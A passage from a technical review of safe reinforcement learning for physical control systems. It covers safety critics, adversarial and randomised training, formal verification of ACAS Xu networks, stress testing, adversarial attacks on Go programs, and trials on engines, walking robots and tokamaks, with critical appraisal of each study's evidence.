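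Srinivasan and colleagues prove that SQRL keeps the discounted risk below the threshold if, among other conditions, the critic is exact and its earlier training covers everything that happens in the new task. Their experiments do not meet these conditions. Discounting is also a weakness, because it lowers the estimated risk of distant failures. With $\gamma_{\text{safe}} = 0.9$, a certain failure 20 steps away has an estimated risk of only 0.12, which is below a threshold of 0.2. The critic may therefore not assign a high risk to a state where failure is unavoidable until the failure is close.

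### CVaR, adversaries and random simulators

One baseline in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments trains a policy to maximise the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of its return. Its critic predicts a distribution of returns. If that distribution is normal, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of the worst tenth of returns (the CVaR at the 10% level) is about $\mu - 1.75\sigma$. A route with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30 then scores 47, and one with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 5 scores 71, so the learner picks the steadier route.

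SQRL was substantially safer than the CVaR method in the experiments. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that CVaR methods do not control the safety of the policies they try during training. The comparison is weaker evidence of how safe a CVaR policy can be after training.

Adversarial training prepares a policy for deliberate or unlucky disturbances. A second network acts as an opponent, and its reward is the negative of the learner's. It can push the robot with a force $f$ of limited size:

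$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\|f\| \le \epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

The two networks usually train in turns, the learner against a fixed opponent for a while and then the opponent against the improved learner. In another version, the opponent falsifies the robot's sensor readings but does not act on the robot. A drone whose altimeter may be wrong by up to 20 centimetres then learns to fly at least that much higher above obstacles. Unlike the κ-operator, this training needs an opponent that carries out its attacks in the simulator.

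An opponent that pushes a walking robot too hard at the start will knock it over before it can learn anything, so developers often increase the force gradually, as in the curriculum adversarial training that Prashant and Easwaran tested. But the robot learns to handle only the disturbances that the opponent can produce, so training against pushes alone won't teach it to cope with a broken sensor.

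In domain randomisation, which requires no opponent, the simulator draws properties such as mass, friction and motor strength at random from set ranges at the start of each run. The policy isn't given these values, so it has to work across the ranges. Training optimises average performance over the ranges, whereas a robust MDP optimises the worst case. If a drone's payload is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2 kilograms, a policy that crashes only above 1.9 kilograms fails in 5% of training runs. Training may still produce this policy if it flies faster with lighter loads.

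In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) tested how far randomising the physics during training protects a simulated four-legged robot. They trained a PPO policy this way, then added noise to its actions, pushed the robot and put it on uneven ground. The policy's success rate collapsed even when the noise was infrequent. Pushes caused a more gradual decline.

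Their own method adds a safety critic that predicts whether the robot will stay on its feet over the next $H$ steps. They store the rare falls separately and keep replaying them, because the critic would otherwise get worse at predicting falls as the robot improves. The method uses several critics and averages their most pessimistic predictions. A filter then changes the action as little as needed to satisfy a condition similar to that of a barrier function.

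This combination had the highest success rates under both noise and pushes, beating a filter with a learned barrier function that looks only one step ahead. Looking 25 steps ahead, or half a second, gave the best compromise. At 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and often too cautious, and performance tended to drop.

The filter has a weakness in unfamiliar situations. If the proposed action $u^0$ misses the safety condition by an amount $m$, the filter corrects it to

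$$u = u^0 + \frac{m}{\|a\|^2 + \sigma^2/\lambda_s}\,a,$$

where $a$ is the direction that improves predicted safety fastest, $\sigma$ measures the disagreement between the critics, and $\lambda_s$ is a constant. More disagreement means a smaller correction. With $\|a\| = 1$ and $m = 0.4$, the action changes by 0.4 if the critics agree, but by only 0.2 if $\sigma^2/\lambda_s = 1$. The pessimistic averaging may offset this by making $m$ larger, but the formula doesn't ensure that it will.

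Ju and colleagues tested their robot on rougher ground and with stronger pushes than in training, but they used the same simulator for training and testing. If the simulator models the contact between foot and ground incorrectly, the error affects both and does not show up in the results.

### Mixing a safe controller with a learner

All the learners described so far in this section have to fail somewhere before they know what to avoid. In *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024) wanted to avoid failures from the first run, as a doctor must when treating a new patient. Their method, RL-AR, combines a learner with a model predictive controller. This controller uses an approximate model to plan several steps ahead within the safety limits, carries out the first step and plans again.

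RL-AR takes a weighted average of the two proposed actions:

$$a = \beta(s)\,a_{\text{controller}} + \big(1-\beta(s)\big)\,a_{\text{learner}}$$

The weight $\beta(s)$ starts close to 1 in every state. If the controller recommends 2 units of insulin and the learner 6, a weight of 0.95 on the controller gives 2.2 units. A small network then adjusts the weight in each state to maximise the estimated return. Frequently visited states have more influence on this network, so the weight tends to shift to the learner there first and to stay with the controller in states the learner has rarely visited.

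Tian and colleagues simulated two versions of blood-sugar control, a chemical reactor that may explode outside its limits, and a pole balanced on a cart. The table shows the average number of failures in the first 100 training runs, over five seeds:

| Method | Blood sugar, insulin only | Blood sugar, two hormones | Reactor | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-AR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predictive controller alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
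| Learned corrections to the controller | 7.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| CPO | 8.0 | 72.4 | 100 | 21.8 |
| Learner without safety measures (SAC) | 19.0 | 59.4 | 99.2 | 93.6 |

CPO and SAC started without a model in this test, so the comparison favours RL-AR. Tian and colleagues therefore also trained CPO and SAC on the approximate model first. This made both methods fail less often but did not eliminate their failures.

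The predictive controller had no failures on its own, so RL-AR's contribution is to improve performance without reducing safety. After training, RL-AR's return was clearly higher than the controller's in all four tasks. It also beat SAC in three of them and was competitive in the fourth. In a limited number of early runs in the reactor and cart-pole tasks, however, RL-AR had a lower return than the controller alone.

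RL-AR's safety depends on the accuracy of its controller's model. Tian and colleagues changed two of the simulated patient's parameters to test how much model error it could tolerate. Failures occurred only when both of the patient's values were at or below three-eighths of those in the model. This is a wide margin, but the test used the same equations for the patient and the model. A real patient can also differ in ways the equations leave out, such as an infection that changes the response to insulin.

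Averaging two actions can be dangerous in other applications. If the controller steers left around a pillar and the learner steers right, the averaged action can steer straight into it. The published theorem bounds how far the mixed policy's return can differ from the controller's, but not the probability of failure. Even if the 500 failure-free runs per task had all used one fixed policy, they would rule out only failure rates above about 0.6%.

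### Dangerous states that training seldom visits

A learner that always starts from the same place gets little practice in states that are hard to reach. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with RARE, a method that stores states from earlier runs and restarts training from the ones where the policy has most to gain. At regular intervals, RARE simulates many runs from each stored state to measure how well the current policy does there.

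RARE ranks the stored states by regret, the gap between the best possible performance and the current one. The best possible performance is unknown, so RARE uses the best result so far from similar states. Suppose the policy now succeeds in 38% of runs from one state and 70% from another, and the best known rates are 40% and 95%. The regret is 2 points for the first state and 25 for the second, so RARE concentrates on the second, even though the policy already succeeds there more often. A learner that ranked states by current performance alone could spend much of its training in states where failure is unavoidable.

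The main test was Racetrack, in which a car has to reach a finishing line without hitting a wall, and its attempts to change speed sometimes fail. On one map, the policy trained with RARE reached the goal with probability 0.74, compared with 0.5 for standard deep Q-learning and 0.65 for Go-Explore, which, like RARE, restarts from stored states but prefers the least visited ones. RARE also beat both methods on two harder maps and roughly matched them on a fourth. In a grid task with moving obstacles, RARE found the goal but deep Q-learning never did.

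These averages leave out every training run that never reached the goal, so they show how good the successful policies are but not how reliably the method produces one. The measurements also take a lot of computing. During training, RARE estimated success rates to within 5 percentage points, which can take about 740 runs per state by a standard statistical bound. The 127 stored states on one map could therefore need about 94,000 runs, compared with 10,000 training runs between measurements.

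RARE is designed to seek out states where the policy fails, so it should be run in a simulator. A success rate of 74%, even in simulation, is far too low for a safety-critical system. The study's main contribution is a way to find weaknesses that ordinary training rarely exposes.

### Coupled risk-sensitive control

Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, published in November 2026, divide the work between two controllers that act at the same time. A regular controller chooses an action $u$ to keep the running cost of the task low. An emergency controller chooses an action $v$ to keep the system in its safe states. It maximises the rate

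$$\lambda = \lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{n} \log \Pr(\text{no failure in the first } n \text{ steps}),$$

and assumes that the regular controller will take the worst action for safety. A system that survives each step with probability 0.999 has a rate of about −0.001, and one that never fails has a rate of 0. Lin and colleagues call the problem risk-sensitive because this rate has the same mathematical form as an exponential-utility criterion.

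The emergency controller learns with a variant of Q-learning:

$$Q(s,u,v) \leftarrow Q(s,u,v) + \alpha\Big[\mathbb{1}\{s' \text{ safe}\}\,\frac{\max_{v'}\min_{u'} Q(s',u',v')}{Q(s_0,u_0,v_0)} - Q(s,u,v)\Big]$$

The factor $\mathbb{1}\{s' \text{ safe}\}$ is 0 if the step leads to failure, which lowers the estimate. Dividing by the value of a fixed reference entry keeps the numbers from growing or shrinking without limit. The regular controller learns more slowly so that it can adapt to an emergency controller that has almost converged. It plans as if the system will survive. This makes no difference if the emergency controller guarantees safety, but otherwise the regular controller plans for runs that avoid failure by luck.

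Lin and colleagues prove that the emergency estimates converge in finite problems under certain conditions. If some emergency action keeps the system safe whatever the regular controller does, the limiting policy never fails. The guarantee doesn't cover exploration during training or a policy whose training stopped early.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on a 5×5 grid with three dangerous squares and on a simplified version of a Safety-Gymnasium driving task with 169 safe states. Over 100 seeds, the final policies had a violation probability of exactly zero. Two earlier methods also designed to keep every state safe had high violation rates and reached the goal less often. They calculated these probabilities from the finite models instead of estimating them from test runs, so the zero has no sampling error.

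The tasks make this result easier to achieve than it may seem. The emergency controller has only two options, "Normal" and "Shield", and Shield blocks every move into a dangerous square by construction, so the learner only has to discover that it should use Shield where there is danger. On the grid, Shield also lowers the chance of moving in the intended direction from 70% to 60%, so using it can slow the learner down. The competing methods had the same two options and often failed to use them well, which is evidence that the new learning rule is better at choosing between them.

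The driving result also depends on how Lin and colleagues simplified the task. In their model, every move starts from one of a fixed set of positions, headings and speeds. A car in the full simulator would often finish a move slightly off these positions, so its next move would start from a state the model does not contain.

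## Checking a finished controller

Once training ends, the policy is fixed, and engineers can examine it like any other software, whatever method produced it. The most ambitious check is a mathematical proof that the policy never breaks a given requirement.

### Turning a network into constraints

Most of the policies that engineers try to verify are neural networks built from ReLUs, units that compute $\max(0,x)$. A verifier is a program that searches for an input on which the network would violate the requirement. If it proves that none exists, the requirement holds for every input, including untested ones.

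Take a toy braking controller whose only input is the distance $x$ to an obstacle, in metres. It computes

$$h_1 = \max(0,\,x-4), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,6-x)$$

and brakes unless $h_1 \ge h_2$. The requirement is that it always brakes for obstacles within 4.5 metres. A violation would need $0 \le x \le 4.5$ and $h_1 \ge h_2$. In this range $6-x$ is always positive, so $h_2 = 6-x$. The other unit has two cases. If $h_1$ is zero, a violation needs $0 \ge 6-x$, which means a distance of at least 6 metres. If $h_1 = x-4$, it needs $x-4 \ge 6-x$, which means at least 5 metres. Neither is possible within 4.5 metres, so the controller meets the requirement. If the requirement covered obstacles up to 5.5 metres away, the verifier would return a counterexample, such as $x = 5.2$.

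With two cases per ReLU, a network of 300 ReLUs has $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an algorithm that avoids checking most of them. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear inequalities, by letting variables temporarily violate the ReLU equations during the search for a solution. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after repeated corrections have failed. It also uses the known range of each variable to rule out cases, as the example did for $h_2$. Splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. The problem is NP-complete, so any known method will be too slow on some networks.

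### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's policy was originally a table of more than 2 gigabytes, large enough to be a problem for certified aircraft hardware. Developers trained 45 networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. The networks therefore learned by imitation rather than trial and error, but Reluplex works the same way however a network was trained.

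Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left turn, weak right turn, strong left turn and strong right turn. The table shows some of the results, with total times for the networks on which Reluplex reached an answer.

| Requirement | Networks | Result | Time |
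|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "clear of conflict" stays good when the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory in similar conditions | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
| Never "clear of conflict" with an intruder directly ahead (first version) | 42 | All proved | 8 hours |
| "Strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
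| No strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | Timed out | – |
| After "weak left", only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" when vertical separation is large | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The 35 counterexamples turned out acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. The requirement had been too strict. The last counterexample was a real disagreement between the network and the table. Simulations had already shown the same problem, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

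Katz and colleagues also checked how far the inputs could shift before the advisory changed. At three of five arbitrarily chosen points, no shift of up to 0.1 in any input changed it. The proof for one of these points took 6 seconds for shifts of up to 0.01 and 4 hours for shifts of up to 0.1, so proof time rises steeply with the range of shifts checked.

These proofs cover only single decisions, so a network that never outputs "clear of conflict" for an intruder straight ahead may still turn the aircraft too late. Reluplex also used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding error but acknowledged that this does not guarantee a correct result.

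### From one decision to a whole run

To check a whole run, a verifier starts with a set of possible initial states and computes every state the system can reach in one step under the policy. It then repeats the calculation from the new set, up to a chosen horizon. Reachability analysis for shields is similar, but here the verifier doesn't have to search for the best action, because the policy determines the action.

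The exact set of reachable states usually has a complicated shape, so the verifier replaces it with a simpler, larger set that contains it. If the larger set includes no failure states, the policy is safe up to the horizon. If only some of its states are failure states, the check is inconclusive, because the system may be unable to reach those states.

The excess can grow quickly. Suppose a robot is 4 to 5 metres from a charging point, and its policy covers half the remaining distance at each step. After one step it is 2 to 2.5 metres away. A crude verifier that treats distance and movement as unrelated subtracts 2 to 2.5 metres from 4 to 5 and gets 1.5 to 3 metres. At each step the true range halves in width while the computed range widens by half, so after ten steps the true range is a millimetre wide and the computed one is 58 metres wide. Better verifiers track the link between distance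 and movement or split the initial set into small pieces, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) compares verification tools on networks that are still small. These include the ACAS Xu networks and policies for balancing a pole, landing a simulated spacecraft and guiding an aircraft back into formation. The leading tools calculate upper and lower limits for each unit instead of solving the constraints exactly, and they handle many requirements much better than exact solvers do.

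Progress on longer horizons is harder to measure. Only three of the approaches in the survey's overview consider more than one decision at a time, and no standard benchmark exists for comparing them. Policies with memory are also difficult to verify, because their next action depends on everything they have observed so far. Transformers, a newer type of network, violate the assumption of piecewise linearity that many verifiers depend on.

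Some newer tools map the region in which a policy picks unsafe actions, which is more useful for repairs than a single counterexample. For a network that handles vertical collision avoidance, an exact method took an hour and 46 minutes, while a sampling method called RF-ProVe found 90.5% of the region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. Because the sampled map misses some unsafe states, it can guide retraining but cannot show that the policy is safe elsewhere.

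Even an exact proof over a long horizon applies only to the modelled system, as do the proofs behind shields. Marzari and colleagues note that most methods assume the dynamics are known or accurately approximated.

### Searching for likely failures

A search for failures needs only a simulator, which can include the real control software and far more detail than a verifier can handle. Finding a failure is often too easy, because an oncoming car can always swerve into the lane too late for any controller to avoid a crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore describes a method that looks for the most likely path to failure.

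The method trains a second learner to choose the disturbances, such as gusts or the movements of other vehicles. The learner receives

$$r = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in failure} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without failure} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

where $R_E$ is a fixed bonus, $d$ is the distance by which the system missed failure, and $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of the disturbance $x_t$ in state $s_t$. The miss distance shows the learner whether it is getting closer. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the paths that end in failure, the likeliest has the highest return. For example, a path that needs one gust with a probability of 0.001 scores −6.9 for that gust. A path that needs three gusts with a probability of 0.05 each scores −9.0, so the learner prefers the single strong gust.

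Lee and colleagues applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, the related system for crewed aircraft. The learner controlled the pilots' manoeuvres. In 18 of 100 simulated encounters, it found a way to bring two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The search deliberately picked unfortunate manoeuvres, so this figure is not a collision rate. Without such a search, another version of the system had a near-collision in about 1 in 5,700 encounters, out of about 6 million.

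In several failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot takes to respond to an advisory, and the pilot then began to climb towards the other aircraft from below. In others, a pilot first manoeuvred against the advisory, which is rare in practice. Lee and colleagues reported the findings to the development team. They also built a version of the test that runs the old and new systems side by side and rewards the learner for making only the new one fail, which helps to find faults introduced by an upgrade.

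The search found no near-collision in the other 82 encounters, and Lee and colleagues say it is uncertain whether none was possible or the search missed one. The simulated sensors had no noise, so the 100 encounters provide no evidence about errors caused by noisy sensors.

Lee and colleagues used a tree search that needs no access to the simulator's internal state. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced the tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which found more likely failures with less computation. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) extended the method to ships in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*. Their learner steers several other vessels towards a ship with a collision-avoidance system. The learner has a memory because suppliers often keep the inner workings of their components secret, so it must infer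 what it cannot observe. The reward discourages abrupt changes of course, so the collisions involve plausible traffic. The trained learner worked in different encounters, and the researchers could also adapt it to work against another version of the avoidance system.

If a test has only a few settings, engineers can look for the boundary between success and failure directly. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) does this for a car controller, starting at the extreme combinations of settings. When two neighbouring extremes give different results, the method narrows down where between them the result changes. Because a search along the edges can miss failures in the middle, the study also ran a full grid of 1,152 trials as a reference.

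### Estimating how rare a failure is

The probability of the likeliest failure path can be far below the total probability of failure. If there are a thousand different paths to a crash, each with a probability of one in a million, the total risk is one in a thousand. Importance sampling estimates this total. It makes dangerous disturbances more common in the simulator and then corrects for the change:

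$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{\text{run } i \text{ fails}\}\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here $p(x_i)$ is the real probability of the disturbances in run $i$, and $q(x_i)$ is their probability in the altered simulator. The ratio $p(x_i)/q(x_i)$ is the run's importance weight.

Suppose a drone meets a violent gust on one flight in 1,000 and crashes in 20% of those flights, but never in calmer air. Its true risk is 0.02%. Ordinary simulation of 1,000 flights has an 82% chance of producing no crash at all. An engineer instead sets the simulator to produce the gust in half of all flights. About 500 of 1,000 flights then have a gust, and about 100 of them crash. The weight of each crash is $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$, so the estimate is

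$$\hat p = \frac{100 \times 0.002}{1000} = 0.0002,$$

which is the correct 0.02%. The typical error is about 10% of this figure. Ordinary simulation would need roughly 550,000 flights for the same precision.

The correction works well only if the engineer has guessed the cause of failure. Suppose the drone's software also crashes on one calm flight in 2,000, which raises the true risk to 0.07%. The altered simulator produces only about 500 calm flights, so there is a 78% chance that none of them crashes. The estimate then stays near 0.02%, and its error appears small. If one calm flight does crash, its weight of about 2 raises the estimate to 0.22%. The method is correct on average, but a single result can be far too low or far too high.

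Lee and colleagues note that importance sampling had already helped find rare events faster, but that it does not use the problem's step-by-step structure. Its weights can also become enormous over long runs, as they can when a learner reuses data from earlier policies.

### Perturbation tests

A perturbation test applies a planned set of disturbances and measures how performance changes. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) uses separate "perturbation agents" to disturb the inputs of controllers that relieve overloaded power lines in a simulated grid. The disturbances represent natural faults and attacks.

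*Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025) describes a development procedure with seven stages, from writing requirements to using the finished system. Developers train and evaluate several algorithms, then compare them before approving one. They test each policy by hiding some of its observations, adding noise to its sensors and actions, delaying its inputs, and changing the environment.

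The published version, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, March 2026), used a drone landing as its example. Without suitable training, failure rates rose by up to 60% when several disturbances occurred together. Four disturbances at five levels each make 625 combinations. Testing each combination with 300 failure-free flights, enough to support a failure rate below 1%, would take 187,500 flights.

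A companion paper by the same group, *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026), gives more detail. Its tests include sensor delays of up to five frames, blocking up to half of the field of view, and winds of up to 40 miles per hour. The measures are the success rate and the smallest distance to an obstacle. A simulated drone trained with PPO had to fly around a tree:

| Wind speed (m/s) | Success rate |
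|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

Replacing the single tree with a cluster of three reduced the success rate to 90% even without wind. In its 2025 presentation, the group reports that adding wind to training raised the success rate from 55% to 95%.

Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the original drone is safe to use in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second if conditions otherwise resemble those in training. The evidence is thin. They flew about 20 trials per condition, and one failure in 20 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 22%. The success rate also leaves out near misses. According to the paper, the drone came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres even in still air, although according to the earlier presentation it kept its distance.

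If the disturbances come from an attacker, a controller may pass the test only because the attack was weak. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six protected policies against 432 learned attackers, all trained with the same method but different settings. The strongest attackers against one policy were mostly not the strongest against another. If one attack fails at its standard settings, a developer therefore has little evidence that the controller would withstand others.

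### Superhuman Go programs with a simple weakness

Programs that play Go provide clear evidence that excellent average performance can hide a serious weakness. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network without limit but could not inspect its weights, and during games it could only make legal moves.

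An adversary trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train the Go program KataGo won more than 97% of its games against a superhuman version. It lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones, which KataGo did not defend until it was too late to save them. The adversary was otherwise a weak player and lost to human amateurs. Searching more positions helped KataGo only partly. It still lost 72% of games when it examined 10 million positions per move. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several other superhuman programs.

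Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three repairs. KataGo's developer had already added examples of the attack to its training. The researchers themselves tried nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender, and also built a program with a different type of network, a vision transformer. They trained new adversaries against each result:

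| Version of the program | Positions examined per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on examples of the attack, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on more examples, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs made attacks harder but did not prevent them. Training the adversary that won 81% of its games took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, which human players find easy to defend against once they know about it. The adversary in the first row used a new trick that led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.

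A power plant or a drone usually has no opponent who studies its controller and steers it towards states where it fails, so it would meet such states less often than KataGo did. Where attacks are possible, testing a repair only against the original attack can mislead a developer into thinking the fault is fixed. After training on examples of the original attack, KataGo never lost to the original adversary, but after a little further training against the new version, the adversary's win rate rose back to 92%.

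## Trials on physical machines and operating plants

A trial on a real machine includes conditions that a simulator may leave out, such as late measurements, sticking valves and unexpected friction. Each run costs far more than a simulated one, and a failure can destroy the equipment, so researchers rarely let a learned policy run without limits, a monitor or a conventional controller that can take over. A safe trial is therefore evidence about the policy and its safeguards together. Judging the policy itself requires knowing how often the safeguards intervened and what happened without them.

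### An engine that learned on its test bench

Bedei, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Engine Control*, trained a controller directly on a single-cylinder research engine. In this engine, compression alone ignites a mixture of air, fuel and hot gas left over from the previous cycle. The process is efficient and clean but hard to control, because each combustion affects the next. Cylinder pressure that rises too fast can damage the engine, so the researchers limited the rise to 5 bar per degree of crankshaft rotation. Misfires do no direct harm but can stop the engine.

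Before each cycle, the policy chose the valve timing and how long to inject petrol and ethanol. It started untrained and learned without a simulator, because existing models of this kind of combustion are not accurate enough.

Nobody knew which settings were safe, so a conventional measurement program had to find the limits first. It sorted cycles into groups, for example by the timing of the previous combustion. For each group, it started from a safe setting and moved outwards in small steps along fixed directions until the pressure rose too fast or the engine misfired, then turned back. It averaged the distances at which violations occurred to set a limit for each direction. These measurements took 68,000 cycles, more than the learner needed for training.

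During training, a monitor compared each proposed action with the nearest of these directions. It allowed a maximum distance from the safe starting point of

$$R_{\text{safe}} = 0.15 + \sum_l w_l R_l,$$

where $R_l$ is the measured limit in direction $l$. The weight $w_l$ is larger for closer directions and for limits based on more violations. Distances are scaled so that 1 is the end of an actuator's range. Suppose two directions have limits of 0.5 and 0.7 and weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The monitor then allows a distance of 0.7, so it pulls a proposal at 0.9 back to 0.7 and penalises the learner.

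The extra 0.15 lets the learner exceed the measured limits slightly and learn where violations begin. The monitor is therefore meant to prevent only large violations and, unlike the shields described earlier, has no proof of safety.

In one group of operating conditions, the monitor replaced 88.5% of the learner's proposed engine settings with corrected ones early in training, 53.2% after 12,500 cycles and 12.9% after 27,000. Learning levelled off after about 50,000 cycles, or 1.1 hours of running. Pauses for computation, occasional valve malfunctions and misfires extended the total time to about two hours.

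In a test without random exploration, the trained policy exceeded the pressure limit in 19 cycles, by an average of 0.61 bar per degree. A neural-network controller built from the 68,000 measured cycles exceeded it in 330 cycles, by an average of 1.18 bar per degree. But that controller could not account for the limit, so the comparison mainly shows the benefit of including the limit in training. The neural-network controller followed the requested load slightly better, with a typical error of 0.107 bar, compared with 0.137 bar for the trained policy.

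Bedei and colleagues then trained the policy further to get half of the engine's energy from ethanol. The monitor had no measurements for this new region, so they switched it off and relied on starting from the trained policy, making smaller random changes and learning slowly. This phase lasted 120,000 cycles, or about 2.7 hours at the engine's speed. In test runs, the number of cycles above the pressure limit fell from 159 at the start to 64 halfway through and 4 at the end. The load error rose from 0.139 to 0.237 bar.

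The starting policy's 159 violations are hard to reconcile with the 19 in the earlier test, and Bedei and colleagues don't explain the difference. A single test run may therefore be a poor guide to how often a policy exceeds the limit. The experiment also covers only one change of fuel on one engine, so it is weak evidence that exploring without a monitor would be as harmless elsewhere.

The policy ran on a small computer that could not guarantee an output before the next combustion. It met its 9-millisecond deadline in over 99.9% of cycles, but at 750 cycles per minute, a 0.1% miss rate would mean a late output about every 80 seconds. The monitor ran on separate real-time hardware and served as the fallback.

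A simpler safeguard is to give the learner very little freedom. Bedei and colleagues cite an earlier trial on a real engine in which the learner adjusted only the fuel injection, within a range so narrow that it needed no monitor. But a narrow range also limits how much the learner can improve the engine.

### A walking robot with a backup controller

In *Real-DRL*, Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) use a backup controller that also supplies training data. The learner controls a four-legged robot within a range smaller than its full safe range. When the robot reaches the edge of this smaller range, the backup controller, which is based on a physics model, takes over. For example, if the robot's body can safely rise or sink by up to 10 centimetres, the backup might take over at 6 centimetres, leaving 4 to allow for delays in the computer and the motors.

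The backup controller, which Mao and colleagues call the teacher, updates its physics model from the latest sensor readings, then calculates how to steer the robot back into the inner range, where the learner regains control. They prove that the robot stays within its safe range during this manoeuvre if the model's error is below a known bound. They concede that this assumption may fail in unpredictable surroundings, so they add a mechanism that estimates the error during operation and tries to compensate for it.

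The learner stores the teacher's recoveries separately from its own experience. As the robot nears the edge of its safe range, a larger share of each training batch comes from these recoveries. In one of the paper's settings, this share equals a status value that runs from 0 at the centre of the range to 1 at the edge, so at 0.6, three of every five examples come from the teacher. Ordinary random sampling would seldom select these examples, because the robot spends little time near the edge.

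Mao and colleagues first trained the learner in a simulator, with a target speed of 0.6 metres per second, then continued training on the real robot at 0.35 metres per second, in episodes of 15 seconds. Their method, Real-DRL, kept the real robot safe, while a policy trained by an earlier method did not, even though its training had included random variations in friction and delay.

Episodes 1 and 20 ran with the teacher switched off to test what the learner had learned. In episode 20, after 300 seconds of training on the robot, the learner walked safely without it. This is encouraging, but one failure-free episode rules out only failure rates above 95% at the 95% confidence level.

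With the teacher available, the robot also coped with kicks, a side push, a communication fault and a payload of about 1.8 kilograms dropped on its back. The learner had never encountered these disturbances in training. Videos of three combinations show that recovery is possible, but not how often it would fail.

A simulated test shows more clearly what the teacher and the learner each contributed. The robot had to cross uneven, icy ground with moving obstacles. The teacher alone was enough for safety on this course, which it completed in 55.5 seconds without a fall or collision. Adding the learner cut the time to 45.3 seconds and reduced energy use. The robot fell or hit something under each of four other learning methods, two of which had their own backup controllers.

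### Fusion experiments that last seconds

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine a hot plasma, with the aim of producing energy from nuclear fusion. Its main danger is a disruption, in which the plasma suddenly collapses. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) warn in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* that even a few disruptions could cause irreversible damage inside ITER, the large international reactor under construction.

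Smaller research machines can survive many disruptions. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) report that 95 of a series of 251 runs, or shots, on the Chinese tokamak ended in disruption. Researchers can therefore test learned controllers on such machines at a risk that would be unacceptable in a power station.

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) developed a controller that learned to command all the control coils of a tokamak. Several groups have since tried similar methods. Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* that in most cases the learned controller acts on a plasma that already has its target shape, or only plans the settings in advance.

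On the EXL-50U tokamak, the most common cause of disruption was uncontrolled vertical drift of the plasma. Xing and colleagues trained a policy in a simulator reconstructed from an earlier shot, then used it in more than ten real shots. The policy was in control only during a short window of each shot, and the plasma remained stable during those windows. The tokamak's usual system ran the rest of each shot.

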